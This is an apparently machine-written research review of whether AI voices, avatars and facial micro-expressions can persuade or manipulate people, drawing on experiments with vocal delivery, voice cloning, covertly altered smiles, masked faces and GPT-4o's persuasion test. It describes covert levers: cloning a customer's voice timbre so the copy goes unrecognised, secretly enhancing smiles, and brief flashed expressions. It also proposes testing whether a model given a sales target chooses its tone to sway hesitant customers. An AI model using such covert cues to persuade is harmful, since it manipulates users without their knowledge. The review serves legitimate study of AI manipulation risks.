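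A lost frame can change how long an expression lasts, because video players typically keep showing the last image until a new one arrives. If an expression spans two 40-millisecond frames and the first is lost, the viewer sees it for only 40 milliseconds. If the second is lost, the first stays on screen in its place, so the duration barely changes. If the neutral frame after them is lost, the expression lasts 120 milliseconds.

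AVTR-1's own software never skips a late frame but pauses until it is ready. A 100-millisecond delay in the middle of a two-frame expression would keep the expression on screen for 180 milliseconds instead of 80, so a bad connection could make a hidden expression easier to see.

Low resolution makes faint movements harder to show. Suppose an avatar's face takes up half the shorter side of the picture, and the lip corners move by a hundredth of the face's width. That movement would cover about one pixel in the first version of Wan-Streamer and about two in the second.

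Compression then removes some of what is left. Video codecs mostly store the changes between frames, and when the connection is slow they tend to drop small changes and fine detail. A slight twitch that lasts two frames could easily be lost. How often this would happen is uncertain, and *Wan-Streamer v0.2* excludes the effects of limited bandwidth from its measurements.

Some brief movements may disappear before the video is sent. Kravtsov and colleagues trained AVTR-1 to avoid abrupt changes from frame to frame and removed training clips in which faces seemed to move implausibly fast. Both steps make the avatar steadier, but they may also make it smooth out the quickest expressions.

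A slower look of approval, lasting 400 milliseconds, would fill ten frames and survive most of these problems.

### Who chooses the cue

The evidence is strongest that systems can produce cues on request. Voice models follow directions about style, and people who watched Salehi and colleagues' avatars could usually name the emotion the researchers had selected. A system that can produce a cue on request may still be unable to choose a useful one. A system that does choose well may do so because its designers built it to, rather than unprompted.

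Researchers have also tried to generate persuasive facial movements directly. *Be Persuasive! Automatic Transformation of Virtual Agent's Head and Facial Behavior* (Cherni, Bertrand and Ochs, 2024) describes a program that used film-review videos, rated by viewers for persuasiveness, to learn how persuasive speakers move. The program then altered a neutral speaker's movements and applied them to an avatar, which smiled and moved its eyebrows and head more as a result. In silent clips, 89 people rated the altered avatar 2.43 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.18 for the neutral version and 1.93 for one with random movements.

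The improvement was small and depended on the clip. The human speakers had recorded two sentences, and the altered avatar scored well above the neutral one only for the second. For the first, women rated the two avatars about the same and men preferred the neutral one. The altered avatar still scored below the middle of the scale, and looking persuasive does not mean that it would change anyone's mind.

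Some systems choose their own cues to suit a goal their designers set. V-CASS, which adds spoken commentary to videos, uses one model to analyse a video's colours, lighting and composition. A second model, given advice from professional voice actors, then determines how the commentary should sound. About 75% of participants preferred the result to ordinary synthetic speech. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) applies the same idea to timing, using a small add-on that determines when a voice model should interrupt or murmur agreement, based on the conversational style set for it.

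The most complete example is *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), an emotional-support agent that coordinates its voice with what is on screen. It first estimates how the user feels from their words and picks a way to help, such as changing the situation or seeing it differently. It then sets a target for the user's emotional state, including valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how energetic or calm it is).

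The same target controls several outputs at once. A speech model receives directions for pace, energy, pitch and pauses. The background colour follows common associations between colours and emotions, and its brightness and saturation follow the target valence and arousal. The avatar also pulses, more slowly when the aim is to calm the user. If someone described panicking about an exam, PAIR could slow its speech and the avatar's pulse together, so that the voice and the screen suggested the same mood.

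A small component, separate from the voice, reads the transcript during the conversation and updates the avatar's expression to fit. The face and voice could therefore convey different emotions, for example if the component set a worried look while the voice was still following a calm target.

PAIR shows that a system can turn an emotional goal into coordinated cues, but it doesn't show that the cues work. In a two-week trial, 19 people completed 1,093 sessions and on average reported feeling somewhat better afterwards. Every participant used the same system and could turn speech off, but no group was assigned text alone. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of individual components from one another, or from the relief of describing a problem.

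Models also produce some cues unprompted. The clearest case is GPT-4o's imitations of its users, though nothing suggests they served a purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), its newer voice models decide from moment to moment whether to respond or keep listening, so they now partly control how long a silence lasts. Huang and colleagues write that Wan-Streamer can nod, shift its gaze and show micro-expressions while it listens, and that it learned this behaviour from examples of conversation. They report no measurements of the micro-expressions, such as how often they occur, how long they last or whether viewers see them.

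None of this shows a model choosing a tone or expression on its own in order to persuade someone. A fair test would be to give a conversational model a sales target, with no instructions about its delivery, and compare its voice and face with those of the same model without the target. If the model with the target sounded warmer only when customers hesitated, that would be good evidence that it was choosing its tone to make the sale.

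## Does the way something is said change what listeners believe or choose?

The same words persuade people a little more when the speaker sounds confident. In the most careful experiments, a persuasive delivery improved listeners' opinion of a product or task by about a fifth of a standard deviation and raised the share who followed the speaker's recommendation from 76% to 81%. The evidence for other vocal cues is mixed. In a large experiment with AI callers, whether the voice was male or female made no overall difference.

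### One review, read two ways

In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) had volunteers in soundproof rooms read aloud a positive review of a smart TV. Each speaker recorded it twice, once as they normally would and once to persuade a listener to buy the TV. They could use any style but could not change the words. Speakers who persuaded a listener could win a $50 gift card. Online participants then each heard one recording and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to buy the TV and how satisfied they expected to be with it.

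This is a same-words design, apart from a few stray words and "ums". Earlier researchers had mostly hired actors to change one feature of their speech, or had sped up recordings and shifted their pitch electronically. Van Zant and Berger instead studied how ordinary people speak when they try to persuade, but did not isolate any single cue.

| What listeners judged | Speakers | Listeners | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Size of effect |
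|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV, scripted review | 24 | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| TV, with some speakers admitting they wanted to persuade | 49 | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 standard deviations |
| A task, reviewed in the speaker's own words | 45 | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 standard deviations |
| Choice between that task and another | 2 | 1,313 | 76% chose it | 81% chose it | Odds ratio 1.40 |

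The first experiment's result barely reached statistical significance, and half of the second experiment's recordings came from the same speakers. The third is more convincing because it had new speakers and a new topic, a task in which people guess emotions from photographs of faces.

In that experiment, the researchers also asked some speakers to write their reviews persuasively. The persuasive writing had no detectable effect, while the persuasive reading did. This doesn't show that tone generally matters more than words, because the speakers were amateurs writing three to six sentences about a minor task and had few facts to offer. The chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had far more to say.

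The fourth experiment is the most relevant to behaviour, because listeners chose which task they would spend the rest of the study on. It used only one man and one woman out of 44 new speakers. Van Zant and Berger picked them because their two readings differed by a typical amount in volume and by little otherwise, but warn that they may have accidentally picked two unusually persuasive people.

### Why the tone works on listeners who notice it

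One explanation for these results is that people don't notice attempts to persuade them through tone of voice. If so, a persuasive tone should stop working once listeners know the speaker wants something from them. In the first experiment, half the listeners read a notice saying that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second, about half the speakers said, "I would like to convince you to purchase this Smart TV."

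Both warnings made listeners like the TV less, by 0.16 and 0.32 standard deviations, but neither measurably reduced the advantage of the persuasive voice. The notice about payment lowered listeners' liking for the TV about as much as the persuasive tone raised it.

Van Zant and Berger then asked listeners whether it was "pretty obvious" that the speaker was trying to persuade them. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the average answer rose from 4.18 for normal readings to 4.56 for persuasive ones. It rose from 3.78 to 4.25 in the fourth experiment, where nobody had warned the listeners that the speaker might have a motive. So listeners noticed the attempt, at least on average, and it still worked.

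This is good evidence against the idea that vocal cues persuade only when nobody notices them, but it has gaps. The averages rose by less than half a point, so many listeners may have noticed nothing, and they could be the ones who were persuaded. Showing that a warning shrinks a small effect also takes far more people than showing the effect itself, so the experiments may have been too small to detect a partial reduction. A listener may also know that someone wants to sell her a TV without realising that the tone of voice is part of the attempt. Still, if the tone worked only on people who suspected nothing, it should have done very little for speakers who had just announced their intention to persuade.

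Van Zant and Berger think a persuasive tone works because it makes the speaker seem confident, which it did in all four experiments. The persuasive readings also raised ratings of sincerity, from 5.10 to 5.61 in the fourth experiment, even though obvious attempts to persuade often backfire by making people seem insincere. Listeners seem to have inferred from the speaker's confidence that the speaker really liked the task. That belief helped explain what they chose, while finding the speaker likable or knowledgeable did not. Listeners who found the speaker pushy were less likely to follow the recommendation.

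The listeners were wrong to conclude this, because the speakers had no reason to like the task more during one reading than the other. They sounded surer in one because the researchers had asked them to persuade, and they later said that they had tried harder to convey confidence in it. Listeners can make the same mistake about a synthetic voice, with even less basis, since it can sound delighted with a product that a company told it to recommend. El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as a mark of manipulation. False conviction in a voice comes close to that, although it misleads people about the speaker more than about the product.

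The evidence that tone affects attitudes is stronger than the evidence that perceived confidence causes the effect. The researchers controlled how people read, but not how confident they seemed. When the researchers adjusted statistically for perceived confidence, most of the tone's effect on attitudes disappeared, as it would if confidence were responsible. But liking a TV might also make listeners judge its reviewer to be more confident.

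It is even less clear what made the speakers sound confident. Software analysis of 188 recordings showed that persuasive readings were louder, higher in pitch and more varied in volume. They were also slightly faster, though the later group of speakers did not show this difference. Of these features, only loudness and variation in volume were associated with more favourable attitudes. Persuasive readings were only about one decibel louder when the speakers wore clip-on microphones, which is close to the smallest difference people can hear. Adjusting for both loudness and variation in volume reduced the effect of persuasive reading only from 0.10 to 0.09 in standardised units, so most of the effect must have come from something else in the delivery.

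A developer therefore couldn't reproduce the effect by turning up the volume. Training a speech model on complete recordings of persuasive speakers might work better, because the model could learn the useful features without anyone identifying them first. Van Zant and Berger did not test synthetic speech, so this is an inference.

### Voices that resemble the listener's

A voice-cloning system could take on the timbre of each new customer, given a few seconds of their speech. A human salesperson can't do this, though they can try to sound confident.

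In five laboratory studies in Hyun's 2023 dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, people trusted a recommender more, and were more likely to accept the recommendation, if the recommender's voice resembled their own. The recommenders included both humans and AI simulations of humans. Hyun measured the similarity between voices with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a set of numbers that describe the balance of low and high frequencies in a sound and so capture much of its timbre.

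Hyun and co-authors later published related work in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. The work includes four experiments with advertisements, in which people again trusted similar voices more, according to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous*. In an interview with Nautilus, *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said that timbre still mattered after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch, and that it mattered most when listeners had little other information.

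The same paper looks at real investments. In more than 7,000 pitches on *Shark Tank*, a television show where entrepreneurs ask investors for money, entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices were like theirs. The researchers had no recordings of backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so they measured how close each campaign spokesperson's voice was to an average voice, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar to most people. In the dissertation's version of this analysis, which covers 2,791 campaigns, those whose spokespeople had more average voices raised more money and succeeded more often. The advantage was smaller for campaigns that Kickstarter's staff had endorsed.

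In online experiments, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people judged voices similar to their own to be more trustworthy and likable, but average voices had no such advantage. This casts doubt on the theory behind the Kickstarter analysis, so the pattern it found might have another cause. Measurements of timbre also pick up differences between microphones and rooms, and a campaign that could afford a good recording may also have had a better product. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Audio Mining*, linked tone of voice in Kickstarter videos to funding, but nobody randomly assigned the voices in that study either, so its result has the same weakness.

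Jaggy and colleagues strengthen the case that similar voices make a better impression, but they measured trust and liking rather than decisions. In Van Zant and Berger's fourth experiment, a persuasive reading made speakers considerably more likable, yet likability did not help explain which task people chose. The evidence that a matching voice changes choices comes mainly from Hyun's experiments.

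It also comes from AI voices that, in Hyun's experiments, sounded somewhat like the participant but never exactly the same. Many people dislike recordings of themselves, and Hyun thinks a very close match could seem creepy, especially if customers learned that companies were doing it on purpose. If so, the most effective voice would be one that customers don't recognise as a copy, which would also make it harder for them to complain.

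### Synthetic voices designed to sway people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, report much larger effects than any of these. They gave a synthetic female Mandarin voice five manipulative styles: falsely authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent and hesitant. Some tests imitated a shopping assistant that steered people towards a product or discouraged them from returning one. Others imitated a question-answering assistant that tried to get people to accept false information.

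The authoritative voice raised the share of people choosing the intended product from 2.9% to 61.7%, and the share choosing the intended answer from 22.7% to 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues report the first change as a 2,027.6% increase, but that figure is high mainly because hardly anyone chose the product to begin with. The two changes are similar in percentage points, at about 59 and 55.

Moderately friendly or emotional voices tended to work best, and exaggerated urgency could make people resist. Participants preferred authoritative voices for answering questions and more emotional ones for shopping, but the authoritative voice had a large effect in both settings, so people's stated preferences may be a poor guide to which voices influence them.

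These results need a larger replication before anyone relies on them. The main study had 36 participants, and its biggest effect on choice is about twelve times the one Van Zant and Berger found with 1,313. Part of the difference could be real, since Zhang and colleagues used deliberately strong cues and the choices probably mattered little to the participants. But with so few people and so many combinations of voice and setting, each participant presumably heard many versions, which could have revealed the answer the researchers were looking for. However, Zhang and colleagues report that participants often failed to notice the manipulation.

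Simpler changes to a synthetic voice can also affect attitudes. Basic speech software often emphasizes the wrong word. If a customer asks which of two phones is cheaper, a person would answer "the *blue* one is cheaper", not "the blue one is *cheaper*". *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) reports that a voice agent seemed more human and more personal when its emphasis fitted the information, and that people also thought better of the brand. By Klenk's test this is hardly manipulative, because well-placed emphasis also makes a recommendation easier to follow.

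An unfamiliar voice can have the opposite effect. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2024) reports five experiments with 3,684 adults. People rated products lower when the narrator's voice was neither clearly male nor clearly female, even though the voice gave no information about the products' quality. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to unease, which arises mostly because people rarely hear such voices.

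If familiarity is the reason, the penalty should shrink as such voices become common. The best voice may also depend on the situation. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on persuasion by voice chatbots, argues that companies should match voices to the social context rather than look for one voice that everyone prefers.

### Male and female AI callers

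There were good reasons to expect a male voice to be more persuasive in politics. Margaret Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that she had tried to lower her voice (quoted in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, 2024). *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two experiments in 2015 found that voters tended to prefer candidates with lower voices, which they associated with strength and competence. Much of the research also suggests that women are less persuasive than men on political subjects. But men and women often phrase their arguments differently, so it is hard to tell whether listeners are reacting to the voice or the words.

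Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University used AI to separate the two. In their experiment, published in *PNAS* in 2026, about 4,300 American adults first answered questions about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of these issues and a caller with a male or female voice. Defence is stereotypically a male subject and aid to the poor a female one, so the experiment could also test whether a voice is more persuasive when its gender matches the stereotype.

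The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study. The caller asked for each participant's opinion, then gave several arguments for the opposite view. The system used a chained design, in which GPT-4o wrote the replies and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents read them aloud. Participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, though the caller did not mention it during the call.

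Each conversation was different, so the voices did not all read the same words. But GPT-4o had the same instructions whichever voice read its replies, so its arguments did not differ systematically between voices. With 14 voices, the result is also unlikely to depend on one strange or especially pleasant voice.

On average, people moved towards the caller's position, and it made no meaningful difference whether the caller sounded male or female. Opinions on defence moved more than opinions on aid to the poor. Women changed their minds more than men did, but other differences between the two groups may explain this, because the researchers could not randomly assign the listener's gender.

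Accounts of the study differ on how much weight to give a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the project's web page, reports no overall difference but describes "important penalties" for these voices. According to Век, the penalty was small, came from an exploratory analysis of subgroups and needs further testing. The overall result is more reliable, because dividing participants by issue, position and type of voice creates many comparisons, and some will show a difference by chance. The pattern is also one-sided, since male voices were not penalized for taking stereotypically female positions. The penalty could still be real, and it would be worth running a new experiment designed to test for it.

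The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments on low-pitched candidates, in which people chose which speaker they would vote for. A deep voice may make someone seem like a leader without making their arguments about defence spending more convincing. Busby and colleagues compared types of voice, but didn't test whether a caller who sounds certain persuades more than one who sounds doubtful. And since everyone received a call, the experiment can't show whether speech persuades more than text.

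### Changing how people hear themselves

All these experiments changed the voice of the person or system doing the persuading. In a 2016 experiment, also in *PNAS*, Jean-Julien Aucouturier and colleagues changed the listener's own voice. People read a story aloud while wearing headphones, and software gradually made the voice they heard sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Most did not notice the change, but their mood shifted in the direction of the altered voice.

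This is a rare case where a vocal cue had an effect although most people were unaware of it. Lohse and Overgaard found that faces people reported as unseen had no effect, but the two results don't conflict, because the participants here could hear the voice and most just didn't notice that it had been altered. The experiment measured mood, not opinions or choices. An AI company would also find the technique difficult to use, since callers normally hear their own voices directly and not through the company's software.

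### Impressions change more than choices

A voice can improve people's impression of a speaker more than it changes their decisions. In Van Zant and Berger's fourth experiment, the persuasive readings raised ratings of confidence, likability and sincerity by 0.43 to 0.56 standard deviations. The share of listeners choosing the recommended task rose from 76% to 81%, which is equivalent to about 0.19 standard deviations, less than half the change in impressions. A company that picks a voice because test listeners trust it may therefore gain much less business than it expects from their ratings.

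| Vocal cue | Effect on attitudes or choices | Effect on impressions or mood |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive delivery by a person | Small improvement in both, in four experiments | Speaker seems more confident and sincere |
| Voice similar to the listener's | More people accept recommendations, in Hyun's experiments | More trust and liking |
| Authoritative synthetic voice | Very large effect on choices, but only 36 participants | Participants preferred it for answering questions |
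| Well-placed emphasis in a synthetic voice | Better opinion of the brand | Agent seems more human and personal |
| Gender-ambiguous voice | Lower product ratings | Unease |
| Male or female AI voice | No meaningful overall difference in political persuasion | Not the focus of the experiment |
| Hidden change to one's own voice | Not measured | Mood follows the altered voice |

The most obvious missing experiment is a repeat of Van Zant and Berger's with an AI voice. *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) comes closest. In that study, 40 Chinese speakers listened to human and cloned voices making statements in a confident or doubtful tone. They rated how the voices sounded and their impressions of the speakers, but did not have to act on what they heard. People may give a machine's confident tone less weight if they doubt that it has opinions.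 But Van Zant and Berger's listeners responded to a confident tone even when they knew the manufacturer had paid for the review.

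## Do facial expressions, including very brief ones, change what viewers believe or choose?

Facial expressions can change how viewers feel about a speaker, but there is much less evidence that they change what viewers decide. When software secretly enlarged people's smiles during live conversations, their partners felt happier or better liked, and hardly anyone noticed. In the largest experiment with a talking avatar, smiling had no overall effect on how far people followed its advice. Apparently, no published experiment has tested whether an artificial micro-expression changes a belief or a choice.

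### Expressions that viewers can plainly see

For *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence* (2021), Torre, Carrigan and colleagues set up a game in a Dublin museum. Visitors imagined that they had crashed on the moon and ranked six objects, including a life raft and a tank of milk, by importance for survival. A realistic male avatar then suggested reversing the order of their top five, with a comment on each object. Visitors ranked the objects again, and the researchers measured how close the new list was to the avatar's.

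An actor recorded every sentence both with a smile and with a neutral expression, so the researchers could pair a smiling or neutral voice with a smiling or neutral face. The script was the same in every version. The outcome was a decision, but it had no real stakes.

Among the 597 visitors who both saw and heard the avatar, its expression had no overall effect on their final rankings. In an online test, 98 people rated the smiling face as much more positive than the neutral one, so the smile wasn't too faint to see. But with only about 150 visitors per version, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Van Zant and Berger found for a persuasive voice. Visitors followed the avatar more if they thought it was knowledgeable and intelligent.

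Visitors rated the avatar as more trustworthy when it had a smiling face and a neutral voice than when both smiled. It also had more influence over the object they had originally ranked first. The researchers found this difference in influence only after splitting the results by object position, so it may be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment with 101 visitors, the avatar was silent and its sentences appeared as subtitles. This time the neutral face was more persuasive than the smiling one, perhaps because a smile looked out of place on an avatar explaining how to survive a crash. Visitors who found the avatar eerie tended to follow its advice less.

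Other experiments that Torre and colleagues review also suggest that an expression has to suit the situation. In a negotiation game, people tended to pick computer characters whose expressions matched their actions, and trusted them more than characters that played the same strategy with mismatched expressions. In a simulated trial, people gave lighter sentences to wrongdoers who smiled in their photographs but thought them just as guilty, so the smile seems to have changed the sentence without changing the belief about guilt that should have determined it.

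In *Using an Interactive Avatar's Facial Expressiveness to Increase Persuasiveness and Socialness* (Hyde, Carter and colleagues, 2015), a woman working with the researchers talked to adults through an avatar that copied her facial movements live. Software sometimes damped and sometimes exaggerated the movements of the whole face. She was more influential in both cases than when the avatar copied her movements faithfully.

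If expressiveness itself persuaded people, damping it should have made her less influential. Participants saw the more expressive avatar as more extroverted, so each alteration may have given her a different personality that helped her persuade. The conversations were also live, so her partners may have responded to differences in what was said. Designers therefore can't conclude from this result that more expression is simply better.

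*Real-Time Conversational Agents for Persuasive Marketing Content* (Anggia and Sumi, 2023) reports that cheerful virtual agents shifted the opinions of 37 people, most of them extroverts. But the study also varied the camera angle, and the successful combination included a close view, so the agents' cheerfulness alone may not explain the shift.

Cherni and colleagues, whose program learned persuasive movements from film reviews, found that a speaker's facial movements predicted viewers' ratings of persuasiveness better than chance, but labels for emotions such as joy and anger did not. Telling an avatar to "look happy" may therefore be a crude way to make it look persuasive. But visitors in Torre and colleagues' study formed a better impression of an avatar without taking more of its advice.

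### Smiles that software alters in secret

People can see an expression without knowing what produced it. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) arranged four-minute video speed dates for 31 single people in their twenties. During each date, software reshaped both people's mouths in real time to strengthen or weaken their smiles. Participants saw their partner's altered face but not their own. Over 60 dates, the researchers strengthened both smiles, weakened both, or strengthened one and weakened the other.

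People thought their partner liked them more when the software had strengthened the partner's smile. The difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for how individuals tend to give and receive ratings. They most wanted to see each other again when the software had strengthened both smiles. Their interest was then more than half a standard deviation higher than on dates with mismatched smiles. People also rated conversations as better when the software had altered both smiles in the same way, even if it had weakened them.

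Participants gave no sign of having noticed the changes when they were told at the end that software had altered some of the faces and asked whether they thought they had seen one. They also did not rate the strengthened smiles as significantly smilier. But the experimenter had adjusted the software to make its effect subtle but visible, so the smiles weren't subliminal. Participants saw the expression and responded to it without knowing that a computer had changed it.

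This finding applies only partly to AI avatars. Attraction depended on both people's altered smiles, yet nobody could see what the software had done to their own face. A person's own altered smile could affect them only through the partner's reaction to it. An avatar would have to read the user's face and react much as a human would to reproduce that exchange. The partner's smile by itself clearly made people feel liked, but its effect on wanting another date was borderline. (Matching smiles is also different from copying someone's movements, which made a virtual agent more persuasive in *Digital chameleons* (2005).)

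The alterations also changed people's behaviour during the dates. Men's voices had higher resonant frequencies when the software strengthened the woman's smile than when it weakened it. Partners' happy expressions were more closely synchronised when the software weakened both smiles than when it strengthened both. But the researchers measured attraction only through ratings.

*Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016) also recorded whether participants chose to meet in person. Pairs of students who had never met talked through cartoonish avatars that copied their facial expressions. For some pairs, software made the avatars' smiles 50% stronger. The students played a guessing game and then had ten minutes to get to know each other, during which they could agree to stop using the avatars and meet in person.

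| Outcome | Ordinary smiles | Stronger smiles | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood, from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.95 | Yes |
| Feeling of being with the partner, from 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.95 | Yes |
| Positive words in a written account of the conversation | 3.0% | 4.3% | Yes |
| Liking for the partner, from 1 to 7 | 5.48 | 5.80 | No |
| Minutes spent using the avatars | 4.47 | 4.97 | No |

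The stronger smiles improved people's mood but did not measurably change what they did. Time spent is an ambiguous measure, though, because someone who enjoys a conversation may be keener to meet the other person. Results for a third group, whose avatars' mouths only opened and closed, did not differ significantly from those for the group with ordinary smiles, so copying people's real expressions brought no clear benefit.

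More than 90% of participants did not detect the alteration, and Oh and colleagues left out the four who might have. Participants could again see the smiles, and they agreed more strongly that their partner's avatar had smiled when the software had strengthened its smile. In a pilot test, smiles that were only 20% stronger had looked much the same as ordinary ones, so the researchers increased the enhancement. They did not test whether the 20% enhancement could improve anyone's mood.

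In both experiments, people knew they were talking to another person. Oh and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies, which concluded that virtual characters have more social influence when a human controls them than when a computer does. The same smile might therefore influence people less if it came from an AI system.

A company could also use this technique without an AI speaker, by using software to brighten the smiles of its human sales staff in live video without telling them or their customers. Arias-Sarah and colleagues, who released their own video platform for free, warn about this kind of covert control by a third party and call for a public discussion of how to regulate such filters.

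### Politicians with a trace of the voter's face

Software can also blend a viewer's features into a politician's face. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* describes three studies, published in 2008, in which Jeremy Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and two colleagues did this with participants' photographs. Participants did not realise that some of the faces contained their own features.

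People tended to prefer the candidate who looked more like them, especially when the candidates were unfamiliar. When the candidates were George W. Bush and John Kerry, the blending influenced independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. In the study of possible 2008 presidential candidates, party and policy mattered more than resemblance. According to Good Authority's commentary, the findings are evidence that a candidate's appearance can do little to change an election.

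The pattern is similar to Hyun's account of voices, in which resemblance mattered most when listeners had little other information. A shopping avatar is usually a stranger, so it might gain more from resembling the customer than a famous politician would. A single camera image could be enough to create the resemblance. But the studies provide little evidence about expressions, because they used still photographs of political candidates and resemblance is a lasting feature of a face.

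### Faces that viewers do not consciously see

To show people a face that they won't consciously see, psychologists flash it on a screen and immediately replace it with another image, called a mask, that interferes with perception of the face. *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) reports two experiments that used this method. In the first, participants then poured themselves a drink, and thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In the second, happy faces also increased the value that thirsty people placed on the drink. Neither experiment found a change in how people said they felt.

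These results suggest that an unseen expression can affect behaviour, but only under narrow conditions. The effects were strongest in people who were already thirsty. *Affect, motivation, and awareness*, the Winkielman Lab's summary of its research, concludes that unconscious reactions mainly influence behaviour relevant to what a person already wants. An unseen smile might lead a thirsty customer to order a larger drink, but the results don't show that it could persuade someone who isn't thirsty to buy one, or change anyone's opinion of defence spending.

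Even a limited effect of this kind could be worth money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the petition. If hidden expressions worked the same way, they would be most useful to a seller whose customers were already close to buying.

Lohse and Overgaard's result is a reason to doubt that hidden expressions have any effect. The two results may be compatible, because Lohse and Overgaard did not test thirsty people who had a drink available. Some participants in masking experiments may also glimpse the faces. If researchers ask only whether someone saw a face, a person with a vague impression of a smile may answer no, and the researchers will then mistake the effect of a faint conscious impression for an unconscious one.

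Later experiments have also reported that hidden emotional faces affect judgements and decisions. But other laboratories failed to reproduce several well-known findings about priming, in which exposure to one thing influences a later response to another. The drinking result needs a large, preregistered replication before it can support claims about commercial AI.

### The evidence on micro-expressions

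Political speeches provide a more realistic test than masked faces, which are usually still photographs, because micro-expressions appear on moving faces, often while the person is talking. Stewart, Waller and Schubert (2009), in *Presidential speechmaking style*, removed seven brief expressions from a speech of almost twelve minutes to study how such expressions affect viewers' emotions. This keeps the words the same and changes only a few moments of the face. Their cut-off for a brief expression was one second, so some may have lasted long enough for viewers to see easily.

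In *The influence of President Trump's micro-expressions during his COVID-19 national address*, Stewart, Svetieva and Mullins tested whether a single micro-expression associated with threat changed viewers' distress, sadness, anger, affinity and reassurance. They report a significant but slight effect on sadness, and no such effect on affinity or reassurance, which are closer to persuasion. With five independent measures and the usual threshold for significance, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one will show an effect by luck.

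Even if the effect on sadness is real, it came from a genuine expression on the face of a president viewers already knew. Their views of him and the pandemic may have affected how they interpreted it. An avatar has no such history with viewers, who may also doubt that it has any feelings to reveal.

Any case that artificial micro-expressions influence viewers has to rely on experiments that tested something else. The experiment with altered smiles shows that people can respond to an expression without knowing that software produced it. But those smiles were visible, and the alteration lasted for the whole conversation. An avatar that flashed a smile for 100 milliseconds every ten seconds would show only 2.4 seconds of smiling in a four-minute date, so the effect of four minutes of altered smiles is weak evidence that such brief flashes would have any effect.

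The masked faces come closer in duration, but participants in those experiments were watching a screen for the next image, whereas someone using a shopping assistant might be reading a price or looking at a product photo. Also, the behaviour that changed was thirsty people's drinking, which is very different from accepting a political argument.

Artificial micro-expressions might still work. An assistant might show them to the same user thousands of times, and no experiment has tested whether tiny effects would accumulate or whether people would get used to the flashes. A company with millions of customers could also profit from an effect too small for a laboratory experiment to detect. But the claim that AI can persuade people with micro-expressions is still a hypothesis, and the evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect.

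### Why a flash may be lost or look like a fault

Viewers may miss a brief expression because they blink or are looking elsewhere. If the avatar is talking, the movements of speech can hide a slight lift of the lip corners. The face's next movement may also mask the expression, much as the second photograph does in the laboratory. With live avatars, dropped frames and compression can remove the expression before it reaches the screen.

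One remedy is to make the expression stronger, but this can make the face look less natural. In *Assessing naturalness and emotional intensity*, Hyde, Carter and Kiesler (2014) exaggerated or damped the facial movements of an animated character. Larger movements made its emotions seem more intense but its face less natural. They varied the size of the movements but not their duration, so we can't tell from the experiment how viewers would judge a very brief expression. A large movement that starts and ends within a tenth of a second would probably look at least as unnatural.

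Viewers used to frozen pictures and sudden jumps on video calls may also mistake a flicker around the avatar's mouth for a bad connection, and so not read it as a reaction to them. Or they may find it unsettling. In the museum's silent version of the moon game, visitors who thought the avatar was eerie tended to follow its advice less, so a badly judged flash of expression could make an avatar less persuasive.

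A slight smile that lasts avoids these problems, and it resembles the altered smiles that made people on the video dates feel liked.

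## Are AI systems that speak or show a face more persuasive than those that write?

AI systems can change people's minds in spoken conversation, but there is little evidence that they do it better than AI systems that write. The strongest evidence of an advantage is a 2026 trial in which people chose more sustainable products after talking to an avatar than after typing to a chatbot. But the avatars differed from the chatbot in several ways at once, and the chatbot had no measurable effect on people's choices, so the avatars needed only a small effect to do better.

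Comparisons like this one cover whole systems instead of single cues. A company that replaces its chatbot with a talking avatar adds a voice and a face, and also changes the pace of the conversation and the way customers reply. A trial can show which version sells more, but not which of these changes made the difference.

### OpenAI's 2024 voice test

In 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was. More than 3,800 people either listened to an audio clip of GPT-4o or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. All lived in American states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. OpenAI measured how far each version shifted people's party preferences in a hypothetical choice, and measured those preferences again a week later.

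GPT-4o's clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as the human ones. After a week, the AI's effect had almost disappeared, at −0.72% for the clips and 0.8% for the conversations. The debriefing, in which participants heard recordings that supported the opposing side, came after the follow-up survey, so it can't explain why the effect faded.

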